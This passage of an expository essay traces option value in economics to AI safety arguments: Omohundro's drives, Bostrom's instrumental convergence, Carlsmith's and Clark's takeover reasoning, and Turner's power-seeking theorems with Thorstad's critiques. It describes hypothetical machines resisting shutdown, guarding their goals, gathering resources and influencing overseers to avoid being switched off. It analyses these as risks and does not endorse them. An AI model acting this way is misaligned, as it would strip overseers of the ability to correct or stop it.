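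Economists disagree on which of two differences in this example to call the option value. Anthony Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, compares the value of the standing forest with and without the prospect of learning, which gives 230 − 190 = 40. This is E[max v] − max E[v] for the options that remain if nobody clears the forest today. The OECD compares waiting with the best choice the official could make now, which gives 230 − 200 = 30. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that the two quantities are distinct but one bounds the other. The official needs the 30 to decide whether to wait, because he should clear the forest now if waiting costs him more than that.

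Options have this value even to someone who does not dislike risk. The official in the example wants only the highest average outcome, and Henry found that replacing uncertain values with their averages produces too many irreversible decisions even when the decision maker is neutral about risk. Fisher notes that this practice looks irrational but that "generations of benefit/cost analysts, including the present author" have followed it. Environmental economists also use "option value" for an older concept that depends on attitudes to risk and can be negative, so Arrow and Fisher called theirs "quasi-option value".

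The irreversibility effect is the rule that people should be slower to make an irreversible choice when they expect to learn more. Arrow, Fisher and Henry established it for all-or-nothing choices and for benefits that grow in proportion to the amount of land developed. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that it holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails for people who strongly dislike having more in one period than in another. Such a person may save less if she expects to learn more, because she will be able to use her savings better once she knows what she needs. She can therefore be as well off later with a smaller amount and spend the rest today.

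Estimates of how much flexibility is worth in practice are scarce and vary a lot. The OECD describes a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified somewhat more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as whether to count the forest's benefits to other countries. In a survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, by contrast, the cost that people attached to committing before they could learn more was over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. The survey asked only 158 people about hypothetical payments, so it is weak evidence that the effect is usually this large.

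### What the rule needs

The choose-power rule works for someone who is likely to learn her goal before she has to choose. In the example with values between 0 and 1, three options are worth 1/4 more than one if she is certain to learn her goal. If she has only a 40% chance of learning it, they are worth 1/10 more, because the rest of the time she will have to choose without knowing which option is best. As OECD puts it, there is "nothing to be gained by delay" if the ignorance cannot be resolved.

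How she learns also matters. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", meaning that the information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. This is reasonable for a forest that botanists are already surveying, but much less so for personal goals, since many people find out whether they like something only by doing it. Someone who has never skied will not discover at the gate that she loves skiing, and a student who puts off every career to keep them all open may know no more about them at thirty than she did at twenty. For these people a small trial is better than waiting, and sometimes it is worth making a commitment they can't fully reverse to find out.

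Waiting also must not reduce the options' value too much. If delay reduces the value of every option by the same proportion, having three options later beats having one now only if the loss is less than a third, because the best of three is worth 3/4 on average, and two thirds of that is 1/2, the average value of a single option. With two options, the loss must be less than a quarter.

Fisher shows that a well-known model of business investment by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck has the same form as the forest problem, and it includes these costs of delay. Suppose a factory costs £1,000 to build and produces one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for £100 this year, but from next year the price will be either £150 or £50 for good, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, and ignoring running costs, the factory is worth £1,100 today, so building it now brings a profit of £100.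 If the firm waits a year, it can build only if the price has gone up, for a profit of £650. Allowing for the 50% chance of a low price and a year's interest, that prospect is worth about £295 today. The firm should therefore wait, even though it loses this year's sales. But if there is more than about a 66% chance that a rival will take the only site in the meantime, it should build now.

Sometimes waiting closes options too. The OECD discusses the argument that governments should delay spending on climate change until the science improves, because they can't recover the money if the problem proves minor. But the planet may keep warming while they wait, and they may not be able to reverse that either. A person who leaves her savings untouched while she decides whether she wants children faces a similar problem. The money keeps many options open, but she can't use it to get back the years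 she spends deciding. In such cases, she has to compare what each choice would close off, including the choice to wait.

The options have to be ones she can use. Suppose she keeps three options, and each has an even chance of being available when she needs it. One time in eight she will have none, and together the three are worth about 0.53, hardly more than the 0.5 she would get from a single option she could count on. A lapsed professional licence, or £300 in cash at a glacier hut with no shop, may still feel like an option to its owner. She should weight each option by the probability that it will work, and leave out any she knows she would never have the time or nerve to use.

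Finally, extra options help only if the person later chooses well among them. If the traveller knows at the gate what she wants but picks at random from three tickets, the three are worth 1/2 to her, the same as a single ticket. If she always picks the worst, they are worth only 1/4, and she would have been better off with one. Extra options can also do harm in more ordinary ways, and economists have allowed for some of these by dropping the assumption that a larger menu is always at least as good as a smaller one. In the model by Dekel and colleagues, a person may sometimes prefer to restrict her own options, for example by leaving her credit card at home on a night when she expects to gamble.

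Even a sensible person may misjudge what she will choose. Ahn and Sarver state the conditions under which the future tastes implied by a person's choice of menus match the ones that later guide her choices from those menus. They also describe someone who overlooks a taste altogether. If the traveller plans for skiing and swimming but never considers that she might want to stay in and read, she will undervalue a hotel with a library.

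A harder problem arises if a person's goals change, rather than being discovered. H. S. Witsenhausen (1974), in *On the Uncertainty of Future Preferences*, observed that long-range planners usually assume that current preferences will last forever, although political and psychological changes may produce preferences incompatible with them. He thought it was then unclear what finding the best plan means. Suppose a young woman who cares about poverty saves her money until she is surer how to help, but by fifty she has lost interest in the poor and buys a yacht. Saving was the right choice if her decisions should serve whatever she wants at fifty, but if they should serve what she cared about when she was young, she would have done better to give the money away at once, even to a charity she was unsure of.

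## How Omohundro and Bostrom turned the rule into a prediction

The young woman who saved for the poor and later bought a yacht could have put her money into a charitable trust, so that her older self could not spend it on anything else. Steve Omohundro, the computer scientist whose "basic AI drives" Tim Tyler compared to Roko's values, argued that an advanced machine would take similar precautions to protect almost any goal. He also expected it to improve itself, resist anyone who tried to switch it off, and gather resources. He was forecasting this behavior to warn the people who might build such machines, not recommending it.

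### Omohundro's drives

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, predicted that a seemingly harmless chess-playing robot would break into other machines, copy itself and take resources without regard for anyone's safety unless its makers designed it very carefully. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a published conference talk, he compared the robot to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". He called these tendencies drives because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

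The argument assumes little about how the machine works, only that it has a goal, takes the actions most likely to achieve it, and is capable enough to consider changing its own software and hardware.

Such a robot has a strong reason to improve itself, because a better search algorithm would help it in every later game. Omohundro doubted that designers could prevent this with simple restrictions. If they hid the robot's code from it, it would look for a way around the barrier. If they gave it an aversion to editing its own code, it could build another machine to run the improved version. That workaround succeeds only if the aversion covers the act of editing but not the result.

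Omohundro also expected machines to make their preferences consistent, because inconsistent ones waste resources. For example, someone might prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If each journey costs £50, she can spend £300 travelling round this circle twice and end up where she started. An agent avoids such losses if it acts as though it had a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome's desirability, and chose the action with the highest expected number. Rivals in a market can exploit only the inconsistencies they have found, but a machine that can inspect its own design has reason to remove the others too, if doing so doesn't take too many resources.

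A machine also has reason to protect its utility function. Suppose a fault or an arsonist's influence would make a book-loving machine love burning books. It would then destroy what it values now, so by its present standards it should prevent the change. Omohundro allowed three exceptions. A machine might have a strange goal that refers to its own utility function, such as wanting the function stored inside it to always equal zero. It might delete part of a very large function to save storage. Or, as Carl Shulman suggested to him, it might add a desire for revenge and show this to its rivals to deter them from attacking.

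A related drive is to avoid counterfeit success. The chess robot might keep a count of its wins in memory. If its goal is to make that count as large as possible, it can change the number and stop playing, much as rats with wires in their pleasure centres ignored food and pressed a lever to stimulate them. But if its goal is to win actual games, changing the count achieves nothing, and the robot has reason to keep it accurate.

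The argument for self-protection is the simplest. A robot can't play chess when it is switched off, so a robot whose goal is to play chess should try to stay on. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reports that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble explaining this to friends, while adults at some of his lectures stood up and shouted at him.

The nephew is right that the robot has a reason to resist, but the strength of that reason depends on how far ahead the robot's goal extends. Suppose the robot would play 10,000 more games if left alone, and resisting has a 1% chance of success. Resisting is then worth 100 games on average, so the robot should resist even if it has to give up 50 games to do so. A robot that cares only about finishing the current game would gain at most a hundredth of a game on average, so it should resist only if it has to give up almost nothing.

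Finally, Omohundro expected machines to acquire space, time, matter and usable energy, because nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more of them. His later restatement, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways to get others' resources. In it, he also predicts that machines will explore space, develop new sources of energy and try to use what they already have more efficiently.

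### Bostrom's thesis and its exceptions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the prediction its best-known form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The paper begins with his orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could have superhuman skill at these and no final goal except counting the grains of sand on a beach, or calculating the digits of pi forever. The young Yudkowsky had expected a superintelligence to work out what was right and then do it, but Bostrom's thesis allows that it might work out what was right and still pursue another goal.

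Bostrom described three ways we might predict what a superintelligence would do, even if it could want almost anything. If its designers are competent, we can expect it to pursue the goal they gave it. If they made it by copying a human brain, it may inherit that person's motives. And if we know almost nothing about its final goals, we can still ask what means would be useful for most of them.

For this last method he proposed the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is that some things would increase an agent's chances of achieving its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom credited Omohundro with the underlying idea but disliked the word "drive", because it suggests an urge that a person feels and sometimes resists. For example, most adults file tax returns to stay out of trouble, but we wouldn't normally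 say they have a drive to do it.

Bostrom listed five categories of such instrumental goals, which he later developed in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). One is self-preservation, which is useful to an agent whose goal extends into the future because the agent can usually do more for the goal if it still exists. He claimed only that such agents would care about survival "to some degree". A program that can copy itself may not need to protect any one copy, or the computer it runs on, as long as something with the same goal continues.

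For this reason Bostrom thought goal-content integrity, the preservation of one's final goals, was in a sense more fundamental than survival. But an agent might change its goals to win trust, for example by coming to value keeping its promises for its own sake and letting others verify this. It might also change them because others care what it wants, because it wants to be a different sort of agent, or because, as Omohundro had said, doing so saves storage. Similarly, people decide to have a child they do not yet love, expecting to come to love it.

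Cognitive enhancement means becoming more rational, more intelligent or better informed. Bostrom expected many agents to want this, but only where the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. An agent with reliable expert advisers may need little knowledge of its own. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain, since it has less need to process information. Bostrom was also less worried than Omohundro about inconsistency. Someone whose beliefs break the rules of probability can lose money to a clever bookmaker, but if she never bets, she loses little by not correcting those beliefs.

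An agent may also seek technological perfection, meaning better ways of turning its resources into what it wants. Whether a technology is an improvement depends on whose goals we consider. Mechanised looms made textile production more efficient, but handloom weavers who expected to lose their livelihoods had good reason to oppose them. Bostrom thought the case for seeking better technology was strongest for a superintelligence without serious rivals, which he called a singleton. Even a singleton might avoid a technology that it had no use for, that took too many resources to develop, or that could help its subjects rebel.

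Bostrom's last category is resource acquisition. Even a machine with modest aims may keep using resources after it seems to have enough. Bostrom gives the example of an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check its count repeatedly. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it has made a mistake, and each check halves the remaining risk. The first check adds 0.0005 to its chance of success, the next adds 0.00025, and so on. If checking has no drawback and the agent has nothing better to do, it should never stop. But if each check has a drawback equivalent to losing 0.0001 of its chance of success, the fourth is not worth doing, because it adds only about 0.00006.

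This argument leads to unlimited expansion only if resources take very little effort to acquire, and Bostrom explains why he thinks that might be the case. A civilisation could colonise much of the universe by launching one spacecraft that could build copies of itself from the material it found. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet might launch one to gather material for defences and for computers to plan with. Bostrom admits that expansion may not be worth the effort for agents without such technology, and that an agent's equally powerful competitors may already have taken all the resources. He also thought that competition between superintelligences might require important qualifications to the whole list, which nobody yet understood well.

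None of this predicts particular actions. A superintelligence might gather resources in ways no human has thought of, and it might look harmless for a long time. The pi machine will cooperate with people if that gets it more digits, but it will destroy them if its situation changes and destroying them gets it more.

### What the observer doesn't know

Like the neighbour who guesses that a traveller is carrying cash, people watching the pi machine can expect it to seek faster computers without knowing what the computers are for. The machine itself has no uncertainty about its goal, so it does not need the choose-power rule as advice.

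In the previous section, keeping options open was worthwhile only for someone who would learn her goal before choosing. A machine that already knows its goal doesn't have that reason, so it may use up its options as fast as it acquires them. For example, a paperclip machine gathers iron and turns it into paperclips, which can be used for little else, so it may end up with very little power. The forecast can therefore be right about what an agent will acquire even if the agent has no interest in keeping its options open.

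Goal-content integrity also makes little sense as advice to people who are unsure of their goals. If the traveller suspects she likes skiing but isn't sure, she should not make herself want to ski forever, since she might discover next week that she prefers the sea. Bostrom suggests that people often let their goals drift because they do not know exactly what they are. A machine with no such uncertainty about its goal would be less likely to achieve it if it let the goal drift.

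### From useful to catastrophic

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith made instrumental convergence part of a longer argument with six premises. The first two are that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, and that there will be strong incentives to do so. The third is that it will be much harder to give these agents suitable goals than to build ones that merely look attractive to use. The last three are that some of the badly designed agents will seek power over people, that this power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost control entirely, and that this will be an existential catastrophe.

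The part of the argument that leads from a machine's goals to disaster contains four claims: power would help the machine, it will therefore pursue power, it will do so at people's expense, and it will succeed. If each were 80% likely given the ones before it, all four would hold only about 41% of the time. Some of the claims can also be true when others are false. For example, a chess robot that wants a faster processor might buy one with its prize money, which would be pursuing power without doing so at people's expense.

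Thorstad focuses on the step from usefulness to pursuit. His 2026 paper, which builds on the working paper *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, splits Bostrom's thesis into two claims. He calls the claim about what would help agents "goal realization" and the claim about what they would pursue "goal pursuit". He notes that several later writers state instrumental convergence as goal realization alone. Accepting their version doesn't commit a reader to any prediction about what a machine will do.

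Bostrom had noticed part of the gap. He made exceptions for cases in which the drawbacks of intelligence, technology or resources would outweigh the benefits. But these are mostly drawbacks for the goal the agent is already pursuing, as when a sea squirt has no further use for its brain. Thorstad's objection concerns agents with several goals, as in his example of the bank he would not rob. Even if power is useful for each of an agent's goals separately, it doesn't follow that the agent will seek power when it has all of them at once.

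The argument for catastrophe also requires agents to pursue power so far that people permanently lose control, which Thorstad calls "catastrophic goal pursuit". Defenders of the argument usually reply that AI systems will be misaligned, meaning they will have goals people did not intend or would not want. Thorstad answers that this definition is too broad, because it would include a system that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea, which nobody would need to worry about.

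He describes two kinds of misalignment that would be serious enough. A machine might give far too little weight to people losing control, or it might give this proper weight but value something else enough to outweigh it. Suppose a machine counts human disempowerment as a loss of a billion units and each new digit of pi as a gain of one. That loss weighs heavily against taking over, but the machine would still do it if it could then calculate a trillion extra digits.

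Thorstad doubts that training will produce errors this large. He accepts that systems sometimes learn the wrong goal, as when an agent that lost points for every dry tomato plant it could see learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. But he thinks such examples come mostly from simple systems that understood nothing about what their designers wanted. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a machine that gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to test cancer cures. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons.

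This is good evidence that a language model can recognise the mistake in Russell's story. It is much weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do with the power to act, because a system can answer a moral question correctly without caring about the answer. If the orthogonality thesis is true, a machine could understand why people object to the tumours and still want the fastest cure. Thorstad's argument requires training to produce the right motives as well as the right answers, but he tested only the answers.

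### When power-seeking would be worth it

Joe Carlsmith later concluded that he had been too vague about instrumental convergence in some of his earlier work. *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (Carlsmith, 2025) sets out what else must be true before an AI system seeks power in a dangerous way.

Some of his conditions concern agency. The system must be able to make plans and compare them, its behaviour must follow from those plans, and it must stick to a plan long enough to carry it out. It must also consider a plan that involves seizing power. Other conditions concern motivation. The system must care at least a little about what happens in the world as a result of its actions, including outcomes far enough in the future that it has time to gain power and then use it. A system that has ten minutes to finish some code might benefit from stealing more computing power, but it may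 not have time to steal and use it.

Carlsmith expects companies to build systems that meet most of these conditions, because a system needs to plan and follow through to run a company or carry out a scientific project. He is less sure about the time horizon, because many useful tasks are short and he sees no strong commercial reason to build systems that care about the indefinite future. But a company might well ask for help growing over the next five years, and a system could also develop longer-term concerns that nobody intended.

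His remaining condition is that seeking power must be the better choice overall, by the system's own standards. He gives the example of an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She must weigh how much she likes her present life, how much she wants the money if she has to live abroad under a false name, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how bad it would be to get caught, which she thinks has an even chance of happening.

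To see how these fit together, suppose her present life is worth 10 to her. The money is worth 40, but she dislikes the theft enough to subtract 15, so success is worth 25. Getting caught is worth −20. If p is her chance of success, stealing is worth

25p − 20(1 − p)

on average. At even odds this is 2.5, so she stays honest, although the money would certainly be useful to her. Stealing becomes the better choice only if p is above two thirds. If she disliked theft so much that she subtracted 40 instead of 15, success would be worth nothing and she would not steal at any odds.

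This shows why the four claims about catastrophe need to be judged together. The machine's chance of succeeding affects whether it will try, so someone who thinks a takeover would probably fail should also be less confident that a machine would attempt one. Carlsmith argues that the classic discussions avoided this problem by imagining a superintelligence that could take over the world very easily and in many ways. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls something close to this a "decisive strategic advantage". Such a machine would have little risk of failing. It could probably also find a method that its scruples, if any, allow, just as Omohundro's robot could avoid editing its own code by building another machine. It would then have reason to take over even if doing so were only slightly better than its best alternative.

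Thorstad's bank robbery example tests this reasoning, because he assumes that he would get away with it and still refuses. Carlsmith's argument implies that we should also consider other ways he could get the money. A legal loophole might tempt him if he objects only to robbery, but not if he objects to the bank's customers ending up poorer, because they would lose the money either way. Similarly, a machine that avoids only lying and violence may find a way to take over without either, whereas one with the goal of keeping people in control has a reason to reject every method.

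In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that a machine that cares about people's welfare has no reason to kill everyone, but may still have reason to make sure that nobody ever uses their power to switch it off. It could do this by influencing a few overseers and leaving everyone else alone. If its goal adds up the welfare of billions of people, any harm to ten overseers barely affects the total. Clark assumes that the machine regards its goal as settled and sees no benefit in correction. A machine that was unsure of its goal could have reason to defer to its overseers, because they might know something it didn't. He also concedes that his argument does not establish how strong the incentive is, and so "yields an incentive, not a prediction".

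Under Carlsmith's framework, changing what a system wants or what it can do could make a takeover less attractive to it. Societies do both to prevent theft, by teaching children that it is wrong and by putting locks on doors. He thinks most discussions of AI safety have focused too much on extreme versions of these approaches, such as a machine that people could trust with any amount of power, or security that would hold even if the machine had the worst possible motives.

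He finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligence would have a decisive strategic advantage if AI improved very quickly. He also thinks people may be able to avoid this, since slightly weaker systems would already exist and could help secure computers and watch for suspicious behaviour. But people would then depend on those systems to restrain the strongest one, and the weaker systems might cooperate with it, or each stop following instructions for its own reasons.

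## What the mathematical results on power-seeking prove

Omohundro and Bostrom relied on examples, such as the chess robot and the machine that calculates pi, and neither worked out what share of possible goals would lead an agent to seek power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that in many simple environments, an agent that acts perfectly will keep its options open for most of the goals it could have. The proof uses no human psychology, which bears on sceptics' suggestion that people expect machines to want power only because they imagine machines as people. But "most" has an unusual meaning in these theorems, and much of the later dispute is about what follows from it.

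### How the model measures power

The theorems concern Markov decision processes, which model step-by-step choices where the next state depends only on the current state and action. In Pac-Man, for example, the state is whatever is on the screen, and the actions are the directions Pac-Man can move. A reward function assigns a number to each state and represents the agent's final goal. Many goals are possible besides the game's usual score, such as a reward function that gives points only while Pac-Man is in the top left corner.

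The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time, but it may give less weight to later rewards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the discount rate γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 1/2, a reward one step away counts half as much as the same reward now, and a reward two steps away counts a quarter as much. A patient agent has γ close to 1, so rewards a few steps away count almost as much as immediate ones.

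The optimal value of a state is the largest discounted total that an agent can collect from there. Its average over many reward functions is the average optimal value, the counterpart of E[max v] for whole courses of action. Turner and colleagues adjust it slightly to get their measure of power, which they write in capitals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's state, γ is its discount rate, and R is a reward function, so R(s) is the reward for being in s. V*(s, γ) is the optimal value of s under R, and E is the average over all the reward functions under consideration, weighted by their probability. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. The fraction in front puts the result on the same scale as a single reward. A reward of r at every later step adds up to γr + γ²r + γ³r + …, which equals γr/(1 − γ), and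 multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns this back into r.

One action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. The definition compares single steps, so an agent can gain power at one step and lose it at the next. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* (Turner, 2019), a blog post about the paper, gives the example of a clown who gains power by stealing millions of dollars from gangsters and then loses it by burning the money. How much power an agent has also depends on its patience (γ). If one roommate chooses today's ice cream shop and the other chooses where they both live next year, the first has more POWER when γ is low and the second has more when γ is high.

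### Two doors

Suppose a robot faces a red door and a blue door. The red door leads to a hall with three rooms, and the blue door leads to a hall with two. Once the robot enters a room, it stays there forever. Each hall and room has a random reward between 0 and 1, independent of the others and with every value equally likely.

A very patient robot will spend almost all its time in the final room, so it should go to whichever of the five has the highest reward. Each room is equally likely to be the best, and three are behind the red door, so red is the right choice for 3/5 of reward functions and blue for 2/5. For a robot with γ close to 0, only the reward in the next hall matters. The two halls are equally likely to have the higher reward, so each door is right for half of the reward functions.

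The POWER of each hall measures how well the robot can expect to do from there, which is different from the 3/5 of reward functions that favour the red door. As with the traveller's tickets, the best of n rooms is worth n/(n + 1) on average, so a patient robot has a POWER of 3/4 in the red hall, 2/3 in the blue hall and 5/6 before choosing a door. If all the rewards lay between 0.45 and 0.55, the two halls would differ in POWER by less than 0.01, but red would still be the right choice for 3/5 of reward functions.

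An action that leads to more POWER can be the wrong choice for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which an agent can go north or north-east. It can reach three lasting states if it goes north, but only two of those three if it goes north-east. POWER is therefore 3/4 to the north and 2/3 to the north-east. But going north is a detour for an agent that wants one of the two shared states, so north is the right choice for only a third of reward functions. The example with the doors avoids this problem because no room is behind both of them.

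### What "most" means

Early versions of the paper assumed that a machine's goals are drawn as random, independent numbers. Nobody chooses a real machine's goals this way, so a theorem that needed this assumption would be of limited interest. Later versions rely instead on a symmetry in the environment.

Suppose the five rooms have rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in some order. The 5 is behind the red door in 72 of the 120 possible arrangements and behind the blue door in the other 48. The proof reaches a more general conclusion without counting. It pairs each room behind the blue door with one behind the red door and swaps the rewards within each pair, which leaves one red room unchanged. If the highest reward was behind the blue door, the swap moves it behind the red door, so every arrangement that favours blue has its own partner that favours red. Some arrangements that favour red have no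 partner that favours blue, because red is still the right choice after the swap if the unpaired room has the highest reward. Red is therefore the better choice in at least as many arrangements as blue.

This works because the red side contains a copy of the blue side. Relabelling some states would turn everything the robot can do behind the blue door into something it can do behind the red one. An action is optimal for "most" reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour that action as favour the alternative. If an observer is unsure of the reward function and has probabilities for several, the same definition applies to rearrangements of the whole set of probabilities.

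If we already know the robot's reward function, the theorem adds nothing to our forecast. Suppose the only room with any reward is behind the blue door. The robot should go through the blue door, even though the red door would be right for three of the five rooms where the reward could have been.

To turn the count into a forecast, an observer needs some reason to treat the rearrangements as about equally likely. Turner and colleagues note that some may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. The forecast depends heavily on how hard this is. Suppose the designers want the robot in a particular blue room and succeed nine times in ten, and otherwise it wants one of the five rooms at random. It will go through the red door only 6% of the time, although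 60% of the rearrangements still favour red.

### Shutdown and resources

These models usually represent shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave. Suppose a patient robot could end up in any of 1,000 lasting states, one of which is "off". If rewards are random and independent, "off" has the highest reward one time in 1,000. Similarly, if a ghost catches Pac-Man, he can only reach the "game over" screen, but if he escapes, he can still reach thousands of other lasting outcomes. A patient Pac-Man should therefore avoid the ghost for most reward functions, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's score.

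The same count applies to any other single state. For most reward functions, the robot should not stay switched off forever, but it should not stay in the middle of the kitchen forever either. It can pass through the kitchen on its way somewhere else, but it can't come back from being off, so it has to avoid shutdown altogether to end up anywhere else.

Turner and colleagues think their results suggest that agents maximising average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". They also conjecture that very patient agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of any other agents around them. But resources don't appear in the theorems, which also don't establish when an agent that seeks POWER would take it from another agent. Turner and colleagues caution that the results do not prove that a superintelligent machine would seek power. In his dissertation,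 Turner (2022) put the implication more strongly, arguing that because most goals conflict with ours, the theorems suggest that an agent "would very probably resist correction".

John Wentworth, in a review of Turner's blog post, argued that resources were missing from the results because of the choice of model. An unstructured Markov decision process treats the whole world as a single state with no parts. This makes it hard to represent two agents competing for the same iron, or one agent that cares about some places and ignores others. He proposed starting with something like a strategy game, in which players can build or destroy almost anything given enough time and resources. In such a game, events far away depend mainly on a few resource counts, so players who want to affect those events will compete for the same resources, whatever else they want. Turner agreed but thought the more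 abstract theorems were still worth having.

An earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015) does include resources. As Thorstad explains it, the model divides the universe into regions, and the agent tries to maximise their total value. The agent will take resources from a region it is indifferent to whenever it can use them to gain value elsewhere, and it may do the same to a region it cares about. Suppose people live in a region whose value to the agent can vary by at most 50 units. If taking the region's resources would add 60 units elsewhere, leaving it alone cannot be the best plan. Thorstad objects that the designers presumably decide how much weight the agent gives to each region. They could give ours a large weight, and the agent would then bring resources to us. The model does not address whether they would manage to build such an agent.

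### Agents that do not choose perfectly

The formula for POWER assumes that an agent can find every option it has, but some options may be practically impossible to find. Turner and colleagues point out that someone buying a lottery ticket could in theory pick the winning one, but it would be odd to say that she has the power to win. They describe an environment much like the five rooms, with two lasting states on the left and three on the right. Two of the three on the right are almost impossible to find, because each requires one particular action out of an astronomical number. An agent that never finds those actions can reach only three states in all, so a patient one can expect 3/4 instead of 5/6. It does better going left, where it can choose between two states, than right, where it can reach only one. The formula still ranks right above left, because it counts all three states on the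 right.

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop the assumption that agents choose perfectly. They consider any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. The procedure is retargetable if changing the setting can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

Suppose Pac-Man can end up with a ghost, a cherry or an apple, which are worth 10, 5 and 0 to him. If he picks the option with the highest value, he goes to the ghost and dies. Swapping the ghost's value with the cherry's sends him to the cherry, and swapping it with the apple's sends him to the apple, so we can turn one assignment of values that leads to his death into two that let him live. Of the six possible assignments, two send him to the ghost and four send him to a fruit.

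To generalise this, let A and B be two sets of outcomes. A procedure is n-fold retargetable from A to B if every setting that favours A has n rearrangements that favour B, and all the rearrangements obtained in this way are different. At least n times as many rearrangements must then favour B as favour A, whereas the earlier result guaranteed only "at least as many". For a robot that picks the best of 1,000 lasting states, n is 999 when A is "off" and B is all the other states.

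Many procedures other than maximising reward are retargetable. A procedure that picks an outcome at random is retargetable because Pac-Man survives two times in three whatever the setting. So is one that sends him to the ghost when its setting is 1 and to a fruit when its setting is 2 to 6. A procedure that always sends him to the ghost is not. The result is therefore very general, but it also covers agents that have no use for survival. A Pac-Man who chooses at random usually stays alive only because he survives in more of the outcomes.

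Turner and Tadepalli connect this with machine learning through Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects items. Suppose a training method rewards an agent for what it is carrying at the end. The agent can get a key in the first room but has to go further to find a sword. If it stays in the first room because keys are worth more, swapping the two rewards will send it out to get the sword, but only if the training method explores well enough to discover the sword. Agents trained with DQN, a method published in 2015, don't get out of the first room, so no reward for items elsewhere can change what they learn. A later method, Go-Explore, explores much more and is probably much easier to redirect.

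Turner and Tadepalli suggest that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve, because people want methods that can teach an agent almost any task. They speculate that different rewards would also give an advanced agent different internal goals, and that the agent would seek power under most of those goals. They make exceptions for a system whose goals match ours and for one that no setting can redirect.

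It also matters whether the procedure assigns values to actions or to their consequences. At the start of Montezuma's Revenge, the agent can go up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose it will die unless it goes down. If it assigns a value to each action and picks the highest, at least four times as many rearrangements of those values favour another action as favour going down, so it will usually die, even though its procedure is retargetable. An agent that values the consequences of its actions will usually live, because it can reach many more outcomes by staying alive.

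### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad doubts that the mathematics supports the argument for catastrophe, though he does not dispute the mathematics itself. In these theorems, an agent with more power is just one that can expect more success by its own standards. Agents would naturally want this, but whether people would suffer for it depends on the agents' goals. For example, if the only reward is for being off, "off" has the most POWER of any state, and the agent gains power by shutting itself down.

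Even an agent that resists shutdown need not try to control people. Resistance to shutdown helps explain why people could not stop a machine that was already taking over, but not why it would want to take over. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that a machine might lose options by disempowering people, for example because it would have fewer agents to interact with.

His strongest objection concerns the word "most". A machine that is unsure of its reward function weighs the possibilities it considers and chooses the action with the best average reward. It has no reason to also consider what it would do if its rewards were rearranged, so the number of rearrangements favouring each action doesn't affect its behaviour. That number could matter to an observer who thinks the designers might easily have given the machine one of the rearranged reward functions, but the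 theorems make no assumptions about the designers.

Thorstad illustrates this with someone who can help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. If we shuffle the moral values of these four acts in every possible way, helping her is best in only a quarter of the arrangements. But that doesn't make a reasonably decent person likely to harm her. Similarly, the theorem gives no reason to expect a machine with reasonably decent motives to harm us, however many harmful options it has.

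Turner's blog post contains a partial reply. Suppose you have good reason to believe that typing random strings will usually make your computer blow up and kill you. Turner argues that it would be reckless to start typing your thesis, on the grounds that it isn't a random string, before finding out what causes the explosions. This is a good argument for caution if designers' mistakes could give a machine almost any goal. But if their mistakes usually produce something close to what they wanted, the rearrangements are a poor guide to how the machine will behave. Thorstad and Turner disagree mainly about which kind of mistake to expect, and counting reward functions cannot settle that.

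Thorstad also shows that the result depends on how the model divides the world into states. Suppose a robot has nine lasting states besides "off". With random rewards, a patient robot should avoid "off" nine times in ten. Now replace "off" with a network of 90 states, which he calls Dreamland. The robot can move around inside it, perhaps counting a different number of sheep in each state, but can never leave or affect anything outside. There are now 99 lasting states, and the best one is in Dreamland about 91% of the time, so by the same reasoning we should expect the robot to go there and stay.

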